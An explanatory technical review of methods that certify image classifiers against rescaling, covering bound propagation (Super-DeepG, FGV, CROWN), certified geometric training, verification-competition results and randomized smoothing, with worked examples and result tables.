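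Only the slope remains to be chosen. The line stays below every sample if its slope is at most the slope from the chosen sample to each sample on its right, and at least the slope from each sample on its left to the chosen sample. The best allowed slope minimizes the line's average distance from the samples, which means making the line as high as possible at the average of the sampled factors. This is the largest allowed slope if the chosen sample lies to the left of that average, and the smallest if it lies to the right.

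In the example, the sample at 0.985 is to the left of the average. The slopes from it to the other three samples are about 7.1, 3.8 and 0.6, so the steepest allowed slope is 0.6. This gives the same line as the linear program. (The formula printed in Cohen and colleagues' paper has the two cases the wrong way round. Using it as printed could make the limits looser but not unsound, because the final shift corrects any starting line.)

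For the shift, Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal pieces and checks them all in one pass. To match DeepG's tolerance ε over an interval of width *w*, it needs

N ≥ L · w / (2ε)

In the CIFAR-10 scaling test, the largest Lipschitz constant for any pixel was 50.67, the intervals were 0.01 wide and the tolerance was 0.001. This gives 50.67 × 0.01/(2 × 0.001) = 253.4, so Cohen and colleagues split each interval into 254 pieces. In practice, they tighten the result by calculating a separate Lipschitz constant for each piece.

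Precise bounds can also reduce the need for complicated ones. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, Batten and colleagues' method certified 91 of 100 images using 6-degree intervals, while Super-DeepG certified 86. With 1-degree intervals, Super-DeepG certified 98 and took 0.40 seconds per image. Batten and colleagues had reported 28.3 seconds per image, on different hardware.

### Results for scaling

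Cohen and colleagues compared DeepG, FGV and Super-DeepG on four networks. The table shows clean and certified accuracy in per cent. For FGV on the two networks without certified geometric training, it gives the fastest setting that reached FGV's best result.

| Images and network | Scaling range | Clean accuracy | Method | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±2% | 100 | DeepG | 98 | 4.25 |
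| | | | Super-DeepG | 99 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±1% | 79 | DeepG | 69 | 248 |
| | | | FGV | 24 | 2.0 |
| | | | Super-DeepG | 75 | 0.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet, certified geometric training | ±2% | 26.1 | FGV | 15.2 | 0.16 |
| | | | Super-DeepG | 15.9 | 0.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet, no geometric training | ±2% | 59 | FGV | 35 | 13.0 |
| | | | Super-DeepG | 36 | 4.3 |

Super-DeepG's pixel limits are at least as tight as DeepG's by design, which may explain why it certifies six more CIFAR-10 images. But the two methods also use different software to analyse the network, and the table doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

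The speeds are also not directly comparable, because DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a GPU. Super-DeepG's times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also for 10 samples per interval, while DeepG used 1,000. With 1,000 samples, Super-DeepG certified the same number of images in 0.16 and 0.83 seconds.

The CIFAR-10 network had been trained on rescaled copies of its images and on adversarial noise, but not with FGV's bounds in the training loss. FGV certified only 24 per cent of the images. Increasing the number of intervals from 40,000 to 4 million didn't change that result and raised the time from 2 to 166 seconds, whereas Super-DeepG needed two intervals.

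With exact arithmetic, FGV's result should keep improving as the intervals get shorter, because the pixel limits shrink towards single values. Rounding might explain the plateau. GPU programs usually store numbers in 32 bits, which can't distinguish values near 1 that are less than about 0.0000001 apart. The shortest intervals that Cohen and colleagues tried were 0.000000005 wide.

Tiny ImageNet is a harder test because its photographs measure 64 by 64 pixels and belong to 200 classes. Scaling by 2 per cent moves the source of the outermost column by about 0.64 of a pixel, four times as far as scaling by 1 per cent does on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues say that neither DeepG nor Batten and colleagues' method can handle images of this size.

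FGV and Super-DeepG achieved almost the same certified accuracy over 10,000 photographs on the network with certified geometric training, which was made for FGV. FGV needed about 2,000 intervals and Super-DeepG about 40, but FGV was still three times as fast. Super-DeepG's tighter bounds bring little benefit on a network trained to tolerate loose ones.

In the appendix to Cohen and colleagues' paper, FGV came much closer to Super-DeepG on the Tiny ImageNet network without geometric training than it had on CIFAR-10. FGV certified 7 per cent of 100 photographs with 8,000 intervals, 30 per cent with 40,000 and 35 per cent with about 57,000, but ran out of memory at 80,000. Super-DeepG certified 36 per cent with 200 intervals in a third of the time.

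For each of the two Tiny ImageNet networks, Super-DeepG certified about 61 per cent of the images that the network classified correctly when unchanged. The network without geometric training has the higher certified accuracy because it classifies far more unchanged images correctly. But the two results come from different networks and test sets of very different sizes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training.

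Scaling is relatively easy because it has only one parameter. If a verifier divides the range of scale factors into 200 intervals and a range of rotation angles into another 200, it must prove the label correct for 40,000 combinations. Each pixel's curve also becomes a surface, which planes enclose less tightly than lines enclose a short piece of curve. DeepG certified 34 per cent of correctly classified MNIST digits when scaling and contrast varied by up to 5 per cent, rotation by up to 5 degrees, and brightness by up to 0.01. Interval arithmetic certified none of them, although 100 random transformations of each digit had produced no wrong labels.

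## Which network designs and training methods make scaling proofs succeed?

Training a network with a verifier's bounds in its loss function can raise certified accuracy considerably, including in tests with scaling. The effect of architecture is less clear, because the networks that researchers have compared differ in several ways at once. To certify any network, a verifier bounds every pixel over a short interval of scale factors and propagates those bounds through the layers to the class scores. If the bounds widen too much, the proof can fail even when the network is robust.

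### Following intervals through the layers

Interval propagation, the cheapest method, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. Write each pair of limits as a midpoint *m* and a half-width *r*. A convolutional or fully connected layer with weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant *b* then gives

new midpoint = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + b

new half-width = |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …

For example, applying the line filter −1, 2, −1 to pixels of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, each uncertain by ±0.01, gives a result with a midpoint of 0.9 and a half-width of 0.04, four times that of the pixels. Four layers of such filters would turn an uncertainty of 0.01 into 2.56. The real output varies that much only if all the pixels change in the worst combination, which rescaling rarely produces.

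Average pooling and blurring before a stride don't widen the limits, because their weights are positive and add up to 1. The usual nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the verifier applies it to both limits. For max pooling, the verifier takes the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit, which gives a range no wider than the widest input range.

As with the pixel limits, the loss of precision comes from treating values that change together as independent. Suppose an object's edge moves across two neighbouring positions as the object grows, so that one has the value *x* and the other 1 − *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1. Their average is always ½ and their maximum lies between ½ and 1, but interval propagation gives a range of 0 to 1 for both. In spatial pyramid pooling, the same loss can occur wherever a pattern crosses from one cell of the grid into the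 next.

Very short intervals of scale factors keep the lower and upper limits on each pixel's value close together. For scaling by up to 2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues used intervals so short that a pixel's two limits were on average 0.0005 apart, about an eighth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in a 256-level image.

### Linear bounds through skip connections and pooling

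Linear bounds replace the two constants with two formulas of the input x, such as 0.2 + 3x and 0.3 + 3x. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts from the difference between two class scores and works backwards, replacing each value with its formula in terms of the previous layer. This step is exact for convolution and average pooling because they are linear.

Linear bounds can be tighter than interval propagation for a block with a skip connection, which outputs x + g(x), where g is the function its layers compute. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and g(x) = −x, so the output is always 0. Interval propagation adds the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 and gets −1 to 1. Linear bounds keep both terms as functions of x and give x − x = 0.

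ReLU is harder. If the verifier knows that its input *z* is never negative, or never positive, the function is linear over the whole range and nothing is lost. Such a neuron is called stable. If *z* can lie anywhere between a negative limit *l* and a positive limit *u*, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses the bent curve between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is valid for any α from 0 to 1. Max pooling can use the same lines, because

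max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

In the moving-edge example, a = x and b = 1 − x. With α = 0, the lower line is 1 − x, which can fall to 0. With α = ½, it is the average of the two values, which is always ½, the exact minimum. The choice of α can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It handles convolution, both kinds of pooling and skip connections, and runs on a GPU.

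No choice of α removes the loss of precision in every case. Suppose two branches of a network each compute ReLU(x) for the same *x* between −1 and 1, and a later layer subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but the verifier has to use the upper line for one branch and the lower line for the other, so the tightest bounds it can prove are −½ and ½.

### Complete search

A complete verifier removes this remaining error by splitting unstable neurons into cases. In the last example, it considers negative and non-negative values of *x* separately. ReLU is linear in each case, and the difference is 0 in both. This procedure is called branch and bound because the verifier computes bounds for each case and splits further only where those bounds are inconclusive.

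| Method | x + (−x), with x from 0 to 1 | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x from −1 to 1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | About two ordinary runs of the network |
| Linear bounds | 0 | −½ to ½ | Up to one backward pass for each layer |
| Complete search | 0 | 0 | Can double with each unstable neuron |

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that complete verifiers scale badly because of this exponential complexity, while incomplete ones lose more precision as networks get deeper and input ranges wider. Their complete verifier groups images that activate similar neurons and analyses each group together from an intermediate layer onwards. On sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with pixel noise, this reduced the average total time from 13 hours to 5. Such grouping might also work for neighbouring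 intervals of scale factors, which produce nearly identical versions of one image, but the experiments did not include image rescaling.

Even a complete search is exact only for the set of images being searched. When pixel bounds for a range of scale factors define that set, it also contains many images that no rescaling produces. The network may still be robust to scaling if the search finds that it mislabels one of these images. Splitting inside the network cannot remove them, but dividing the range of scale factors into smaller ranges removes some.

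### Being invariant and being provably invariant

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how easy they are to verify. A network that always outputs 0 and one that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are equally invariant, but linear bounds prove the invariance only for the first. Li and Nguyen apply this principle in the Relusplitter benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the competition. It makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function.

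The gap is also large on real networks. In the CIFAR-10 scaling test described earlier, which used 100 images, Super-DeepG's linear bounds proved the robustness of at least 51 images that FGV's intervals could not certify. Cohen and colleagues found similar gaps for shearing of up to 2 per cent, where Super-DeepG certified 69 images and FGV 23, and for rotation of up to 10 degrees, where Super-DeepG certified 65 and FGV 23.

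A network built from scale channels, which run the same layers on copies of the image at several sizes, has an additional source of looseness. Suppose there are two channels, and let *t* rise from 0 to 1 as the object grows. The scores are

correct class: 10 − 4t in the first channel, 6 + 4t in the second

rival class: 9 − 4t in the first channel, 5 + 4t in the second

The network takes the maximum for each class, so the correct class always leads by exactly 1. Interval propagation shows only that the correct class scores at least 6 and the rival at most 9, so the lead could be −3. Linear bounds raise the correct class's lower bound to 8, the average of the two channels, but the linear upper bound on the rival's maximum stays at 9. The proof fails because these bounds still allow a lead of −1.

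Splitting the range at t = ½ solves the problem for linear bounds, because one channel has the highest score throughout each half. But in a network with 17 channels, the highest-scoring channel may change many times over a wide range of sizes, and the verifier must split at or near each change.

Averaging the channels avoids this difficulty. The correct class then scores 8 and the rival 7 for every *t*, so linear bounds prove the lead of 1 without splitting. Jansson and Lindeberg's FovAvg, which averages the channels, should therefore be easier to certify than FovMax, which takes their maximum, provided that the bounds lose little precision at the ReLUs inside the channels. Averaging doesn't help interval propagation here, which still gives a lower bound of −3 on the lead.

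A network designed to be scale-invariant can in principle be certified, but the design alone doesn't prove that the network is robust to rescaling. Yang et al. and Cohen et al. certified ordinary convolutional and residual networks against scaling, so their results don't show whether scale channels or pyramid pooling would make a proof easier or harder.

### Putting the bounds into the training loss

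Certified geometric training, introduced by Yang and colleagues, makes a network robust in a way that a fast verifier can prove. For each small batch of training images, the software picks one random scale factor *s* from the range and computes interval bounds on those images for all factors within a small distance ν of it. From the resulting limits on an image's class scores it assembles the worst case, which combines the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limit for every other class. The loss is

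κ · ℓ(scores at s) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores from s − ν to s + ν)

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness.

Suppose there are two classes and the scores at *s* are 2.5 for the correct one and 1.0 for the other. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.20. If, under the limits, the correct score can fall to 2.0 and the other can rise to 1.8, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^−0.2) = 0.60. With κ = ½, the total is 0.40. Training can reduce this total by moving the scores further apart or by tightening the limits, but ordinary augmentation only moves the scores apart.

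Ideally, the loss would average its second term over all the intervals in the range, but the computation required grows with the number of intervals. Sampling one interval per image in each pass takes less computation but leaves most of the range uncovered for any given image. For scaling on Tiny ImageNet, the range ran from −2 to +2 per cent, and each interval was 0.01 percentage points wide. Training made 160 passes through the data, the first 30 without bounds, so the intervals sampled for one image covered at most a third of the range. The guarantee comes from the verification after training, which covers the whole range.

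Training starts with the ordinary loss because the bounds of an untrained network are too loose to be useful. The software then gradually lowers κ from 1 to ½ and widens the interval from zero to its full size.

Certified geometric training brought a large gain on MNIST. Under the combined changes of size, angle, contrast and brightness described earlier, DeepG had certified only 34 per cent of digits, on a network trained with augmentation and adversarial noise. A network of the same design trained this new way reached 92.6 per cent, with clean accuracy only 0.2 percentage points lower. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 1 per cent or 1 degree. Of the 100 images that DeepG had used, the new network certified 49, compared with DeepG's 43. It certified 42.3 per cent of the full test set.

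Yang and colleagues compared four ways of training the same CIFAR-10 network, using rotation of up to 10 degrees instead of scaling. They used FGV to verify all four.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 83.7 | 0.04 | 5.1 |
| Augmentation and adversarial noise | 76.7 | 38.8 | 7.5 |
| Augmentation and bounds for pixel noise | 62.2 | 46.4 | 5.4 |
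| Certified geometric training | 80.5 | 63.2 | 6.1 |

The network trained with augmentation alone had the highest clean accuracy, but FGV could certify only four of 10,000 images. The network may well be more robust than that count suggests, since FGV missed many robust images in the tests by Cohen and colleagues. Bounds for pixel noise allow every pixel to change by the same amount, even in a plain patch of sky that rotation hardly alters. Geometric bounds are narrow there, which probably explains why they reduce clean accuracy much less than pixel-noise bounds do.

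### The price in clean accuracy

The trade-off is clear on harder images. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet with five widths of the sampled interval, then certified each version against scaling of up to 2 per cent, using the same short intervals for all five.

| Training interval | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Certified share of correct answers (%) |
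|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 28.5 | 9.4 | 33 |
| Narrow | 26.9 | 13.6 | 51 |
| Main setting | 26.1 | 15.2 | 58 |
| Wide | 25.4 | 16.0 | 63 |
| Widest | 25.2 | 16.5 | 65 |

Widening the interval from the narrowest setting to the main one lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points and raises certified accuracy by 5.8 points. Widening it further brings smaller gains. On CIFAR-10, with rotation and shearing, the widest interval was worse than the second widest on both measures, because the network classified too few unmodified images correctly.

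The trade-off doesn't always occur. For a network that predicts steering angles, training with bounds for rotation of up to 2 degrees reduced the average error from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees. It also reduced the certified error, the largest error the bounds allow, from 98 to 8 degrees. The ordinary network had overfitted its training data, and training with bounds seems to have reduced the overfitting. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off neurons during training, gave an even lower average error of 4.9 degrees but only reduced the certified error to 97 degrees.

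### Do skip connections help?

Yang and colleagues also trained a wide residual network, which has skip connections, for the same Tiny ImageNet test. It achieved 21.3 per cent certified accuracy and 33.1 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 15.2 and 26.1 for the seven-layer network.

The difference can't be attributed to the skip connections, because the two networks also differ in other ways. The residual network's blocks have 160, 320 and 640 filters per layer, while the seven-layer network's layers have 64 or 128. The residual network ends with average pooling and one fully connected layer instead of two fully connected layers, and it was trained on batches of 400 images instead of 128. Much of the gain also comes from better classification in general. If 58 per cent of the residual network's correct answers were certified, the same share as for the seven-layer network, it would still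 reach 19.3 per cent certified accuracy.

The cancellation in the x + (−x) example can't be the reason either, because FGV uses intervals, which add the widths of the two paths and so give loose bounds for the skip connections. Each skip path in this network also has its own 1 by 1 filter, so it doesn't pass *x* on unchanged. Any advantage of the design must come from the weights it learns.

Linear bounds can work on deeper networks with skip connections. The Tiny ImageNet network on which Super-DeepG certified 36 of 100 images has eight residual blocks, with 17 convolutional and two fully connected layers, according to Ladner and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues chose it because it had no geometric training. But it comes from the same 2022 competition benchmark as two CIFAR-100 networks whose developers used CROWN's bounds in training, so it was probably also trained to keep its bounds tight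 under pixel noise. If so, this other kind of certified training contributed to its good result.

### Newer training methods and the verification competition

Certified training against pixel noise has improved a great deal. For noise of up to 1/255 per pixel on Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier seven-layer network with 12.7 per cent certified accuracy and 21.6 per cent clean accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen's seven-layer network reached 27.8 and 41.2 per cent in the 2026 competition, helped in part by a stronger verifier, α,β-CROWN, which had up to 1,000 seconds for each image. Some of this progress may carry over to scaling, because Yang and colleagues note that their loss can be combined with other certified training methods by replacing the noise bounds with geometric ones.

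Kaulen's results also show that certified accuracy can understate a network's robustness. On CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 2/255, his standard network had 66.0 per cent certified accuracy and a wider version had 60.3 per cent. But α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the images for the standard network and 14.3 per cent for the wider one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent, and it may be the more robust of the two.

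Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts ran out of time, using almost 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Such searches are even less practical for scaling if the verifier has to repeat them for every interval of scale factors. With 200 intervals and 1,000 seconds for each, a single photograph could take more than two days, so it is more realistic to compute fast bounds on many short intervals.

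The annual competition compares verifiers on the same tasks and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight participating teams, and eleven took part in July 2026. In 2026 a tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that the α,β-CROWN team, led by Huan Zhang, had won four times in a row by 2024. Two developers built Vibecheck, a newcomer, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then linear bounds without any search, finished ninth of 13.

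A high competition ranking is weak evidence about scaling, because most of the image tasks concern pixel noise. One exception is MetaRoom, in which a camera in a simulated room turns or moves along one axis by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Moving the camera that far towards an object two metres away enlarges the object by a factor of about 1.000005. Another benchmark, cGAN, joins a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a given distance to a second network that estimates the distance. The vehicle's size changes with the input distance, but the proof concerns the distance estimated from generated pictures, not the label of a rescaled photograph.

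## What can randomized smoothing guarantee about scaling?

Randomized smoothing has certified about a quarter of ImageNet test photographs for every scale factor from 0.7 to 1.3. The range and the images are much larger than in most of the deterministic tests described so far. But the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies only to a smoothed classifier. This classifier runs an ordinary network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most frequent label.

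### Smoothing over the scale factor

Suppose first that scale factors multiply exactly, as they do for ideal images, so that their logarithms add. A smoothed classifier draws a random number β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, rescales the image by e^β, and records the network's label. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. With σ = 0.1, about 95 per cent of the random scale factors lie between 0.82 and 1.22.

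Let *p* be a lower limit on the probability that the network labels such a random copy correctly. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label for every scale factor e^γ with

|γ| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of the bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326. With σ = 0.1 the radius is 0.233, so the guarantee covers factors from e^−0.233 = 0.79 to e^0.233 = 1.26.

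The proof assumes the worst arrangement of the network's errors. Enlarging the input by e^γ moves the bell curve of log factors by γ but doesn't change at which log factors the network is right. The correct share therefore falls fastest if all the errors lie at the largest factors. In that case, the errors in the example begin at a log factor of 0.233, because 1 per cent of the curve lies beyond that point. Enlarging the input by 10 per cent moves the curve by 0.095 and lowers the correct share from 99 to 91.5 per cent. The share reaches 50 per cent only when the curve has moved by 0.233.

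Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove this for any transformation whose parameters add up. If a separate upper limit *q* on the probability of the second most likely label is known, the radius becomes

σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

which is the same as before when q = 1 − p.

A larger σ doesn't always widen the guarantee, because the network then has to classify more extreme copies. If σ = 0.2 lowered *p* to 0.9, the radius would be 0.256, only slightly more than 0.233.

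### Estimating the probability

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a real network, so the software estimates it from a sample. It runs the network on *n* random copies, counts the correct labels, and uses the standard Clopper–Pearson formula to turn that count into a limit on *p*. The user chooses in advance how often this limit may be wrong, commonly 0.1 per cent of the time.

If all *n* copies get the correct label, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n). The table gives the result for σ = 0.1.

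| Copies, all correct | Lower limit on *p* (%) | Largest certified factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 99.3 | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 99.93 | 1.38 |
| 100,000 | 99.993 | 1.46 |

Even a unanimous vote therefore gives a limited range, and each further widening takes ten times as many runs of the network. For 10,000 copies to give the 99 per cent limit in the example, the network has to label about 99.3 per cent of them correctly. Muravev and Petiushko explain that the classifier abstains if the limit is 50 per cent or lower.

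The 0.1 per cent is the chance of drawing a sample so lucky that the calculated limit exceeds the true probability. If the limit is correct, the label holds for every scale factor in the certified range, not just 99.9 per cent of them.

### Why pixels break the guarantee

The proof assumes that enlarging an image by e^γ and then by a random e^β gives the same result as enlarging it once by e^(β+γ). This is usually false with interpolation. In an earlier example, a row with a single bright pixel gave different results when enlarged by 3 and when enlarged by 1.5 and then by 2. The network may label two such results differently, so the share of the original's random copies that it labels correctly no longer bounds the share for the rescaled image.

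Fischer and colleagues call the difference between the two results the interpolation error and measure it by its Euclidean norm. In the example, two pixels each differ by 17 per cent of full brightness, so the norm for a single row is 0.24. Smoothing that doesn't account for this error is a heuristic defence with no guarantee.

### Bounding the error and adding noise

Fischer and colleagues repair the proof with two layers of smoothing. The inner classifier runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added to its pixels, and returns the most frequent label. The proof for Gaussian noise also works for pixel values, so the inner classifier keeps its label under any change to the image whose norm is below a known radius.

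The next step is to find a limit E on the interpolation error. If E is smaller than the inner radius, the inner classifier gives the same label to the image rescaled twice and the image rescaled once. The outer classifier applies random scale factors as before, but uses the inner classifier in place of the network.

The limit must hold for every factor the attacker might choose and for the smoothing's random factors. Fischer and colleagues found it too hard to compute a tight limit for all combinations, so they draw random factors and, for each one, use interval arithmetic to bound the error over the attacker's whole range. They divide this range into pieces to make the bound more precise. From this sample they infer that E holds with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. To allow for the remaining cases, they subtract ρ from *p* and add it to *q*. With *p* = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the certified range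 in the example shrinks from 0.79–1.26 to 0.81–1.23.

With two layers, the network runs once for each noisy copy at each scale factor, so 1,000 scale factors with 1,000 noisy copies each require a million runs for one image.

Fischer and colleagues also distinguish guarantees by which image the software starts from. In a test, the software has the original photograph and can check all its rescaled versions. The resulting certified accuracy describes what to expect on similar photographs. In use, the software receives a picture that someone may already have rescaled, and it has to show, without access to the original, that both images get the same label.

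For pixel noise, it is easy to guarantee that the received picture and the original get the same label. If the label stays the same within a distance R of the received picture, and the original lies within R, the two labels match. With scaling, rescaling the received picture back doesn't restore the original, so a proof about rescaled versions of the received picture may not cover the original. Fischer and colleagues' strongest method computes a set containing every original that could have produced the received picture, and bounds the error over that set. This takes more computation when the classifier is in use and gives looser limits. Fischer and colleagues say the deterministic geometric methods of the time give only the guarantee for test images.

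In their main result, Fischer and colleagues certify rotations of up to 30 degrees on 50 per cent of images from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. On full ImageNet, according to *TSS*, the interval bounds on the error were too loose and took too long to compute. Fischer and colleagues estimated the error by sampling instead, so the guarantee covered only an attacker who picks the worst of ten random transformations.

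### A grid with noise in the gaps

The method in *TSS* avoids rescaling twice. It rescales the original image to each factor on a grid and smooths only with pixel noise. At every grid factor it estimates the probability *p* of the correct label on noisy copies, which gives a radius in pixel space of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. It then calculates a limit M on how far any image between two grid factors can be from the nearer of the two grid images. If the correct label wins at every grid factor and M is smaller than the smallest R, the label holds for every factor in the range.

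The images on the grid have to be very similar. On ImageNet the noise has σ = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so p = 0.99 gives R = 1.16. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a norm of 1.16 corresponds to a typical change of 0.003 per value, which is smaller than the step between brightness levels in a 256-level image.

To calculate M, the software places a second, finer grid between each pair of neighbouring grid factors. It measures the distances from the images scaled by these intermediate factors to the two grid images, then uses a Lipschitz constant for the squared distance to allow for changes between the measured points. As in DeepG, this constant requires no knowledge of the network, so the software can calculate M once for each test image and reuse it for any network.

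The second grid saves a lot of computation because its images only have to be resized, not classified. For rotations on CIFAR-10, one setting had 556 grid angles with 200 intermediate points between neighbours. With 10,000 noisy copies per grid angle, this takes at most 5.6 million runs of the network, while a single grid of the same fineness would take up to 1.1 billion. In practice the software needs fewer runs, because it stops sampling at a grid point as soon as R exceeds M with the required confidence, and stops processing the image if one grid point fails.

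Using more grid points doesn't increase the chance of a false certificate, at least if the number of copies at each point is fixed in advance. If the smoothed classifier gives a wrong label at some factor, the true radius at the nearest grid factor is at most M. A false certificate then requires an unlucky sample at that grid factor, which has a probability of at most 0.1 per cent, however many other grid points there are.

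### Jumps at the black border

Black padding makes some pixels change abruptly as the scaling factor varies. *TSS* makes every point outside the pixel grid black. Under this rule, lowering the factor from 1 to 0.7 on a 32 by 32 image turns five square rings of pixels black, at factors just below 1, 0.935, 0.871, 0.806 and 0.742.

No Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump. If all 124 pixels in the first ring are mid-grey, turning them black changes the image by 0.5 × √(3 × 124) = 9.6 in ℓ2 norm. The noise used for CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.12) gives a radius of only 0.28 at p = 0.99, which is too small to cover this change.

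The remedy is to list all the factors at which jumps occur. There are at most as many as the image's height and width in pixels added together, so on a fine enough grid no gap contains more than one. The software divides a gap at the jump and bounds the distance separately on each side, where the image changes continuously. The images just below the jump then need to be close only to the lower grid image, and those above it only to the upper one. (The formula printed in the paper pairs each side with the grid image across the jump. This would also give a valid limit, but for the grey border it would be far larger than the radius, so it is probably a misprint.)

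### Results for scaling

The table gives *TSS*'s results for factors from 0.7 to 1.3, on 500 test images from each dataset. "Under attack" means that three search methods, each run up to 100 times, failed to change the correct label. All figures except the last column are percentages.

| Images | Clean, ordinary network | Clean, smoothed | Certified, smoothed | Under attack, smoothed | Under attack, ordinary | Seconds per image |
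|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 89.2 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 79.8 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 51.2 | 42 |
| ImageNet | 74.4 | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 | 1,201 |

(One table in the paper gives 99.0 per cent certified accuracy for MNIST, but several others give 97.2.)

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, smoothing provides a guarantee and improves results under attack. On ImageNet, the ordinary network withstood the attacks on 49.8 per cent of photographs, compared with 36.4 per cent for the smoothed classifier. The developers explain that scaling alone does little damage to the ordinary network, while smoothing lowers clean accuracy. However, the ordinary network's 49.8 per cent is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. The ImageNet figure of 26.4 per cent comes from only 500 photographs, so it has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way.

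The smoothed classifier regained its advantage when the attacker could also change the brightness by up to 30 per cent. The ordinary ImageNet network then withstood the attacks on 8.8 per cent of photographs. The smoothed classifier withstood them on 36.0 per cent and had certificates for 23.4 per cent.

The strength of the noise determines much of the result on ImageNet:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
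|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| 1.0 | 33.8 | 17.4 |

Weak noise gives radii too small to cover the gaps in the grid, and strong noise hides the object. On CIFAR-10 the noise level hardly affects certified accuracy, which stays between 58.8 and 59.4 per cent for σ from 0.05 to 0.12. But clean accuracy is about 6 points higher with the weakest noise, so the main setting reduced clean accuracy without a meaningful gain in certified accuracy.

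Certified accuracy declines gradually as the range of scaling factors widens. On CIFAR-10 it is 51.0 per cent for the range from 0.6 to 1.4 and 43.4 per cent for 0.5 to 1.5, although training used only factors from 0.65 to 1.35. On MNIST it is still 96.0 per cent for the widest range.

The precision of M also affects the result. In a test on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees and small brightness changes, reducing the intermediate points from 2,000 to 200 lowered certified accuracy from 70.2 to 42.0 per cent at the weakest noise level. It also cut the time for calculating M from about 22 seconds to 2.

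### Methods for transformations that compose exactly

Other smoothing methods for image transformations include GSmooth and DeformRS, which handles deformations of the input. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) bounds how quickly the smoothed classifier's probabilities can change with the parameters of a transformation. The software computes this bound numerically once for each network and transformation, then applies it to any image after estimating *p* from 1,000 random copies of that image.

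The framework requires a resolvable transformation, one where applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once with a suitable parameter. Content scaling with interpolation isn't resolvable, and the ImageNet tests cover brightness, contrast, blur, shifts and gamma correction instead.

Those tests still suggest how much interpolation lowers certified accuracy. Contrast is also a multiplicative parameter, but changing it needs no interpolation, so multiplying pixel values by *a* and then by *b* is the same as multiplying them by *ab*, if the software doesn't clip or round them. For contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4, Korzh and colleagues certified 68 per cent of ImageNet photographs, and GSmooth certified 67 per cent. The best figure for scaling in *TSS*, over a narrower range, is 26.4 per cent. Part of the difference may be because changing the contrast leaves shapes intact and is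 easier for a network to tolerate.

The framework certified 49 per cent of photographs against shifts of up to 56 pixels, compared with 45 per cent for GSmooth and 28 per cent for the method from *TSS*. With 500 photographs, the gain over GSmooth is within the sampling error.

### Multiplied parameters and resampling loss

Muravev and Petiushko smooth over a multiplicative parameter directly, without taking logarithms. They draw the random factor from a Rayleigh distribution, a lopsided curve over the positive numbers, and set its median to 1. The certified range then runs from

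√(ln p / ln ½) to √(ln(1 − p) / ln ½)

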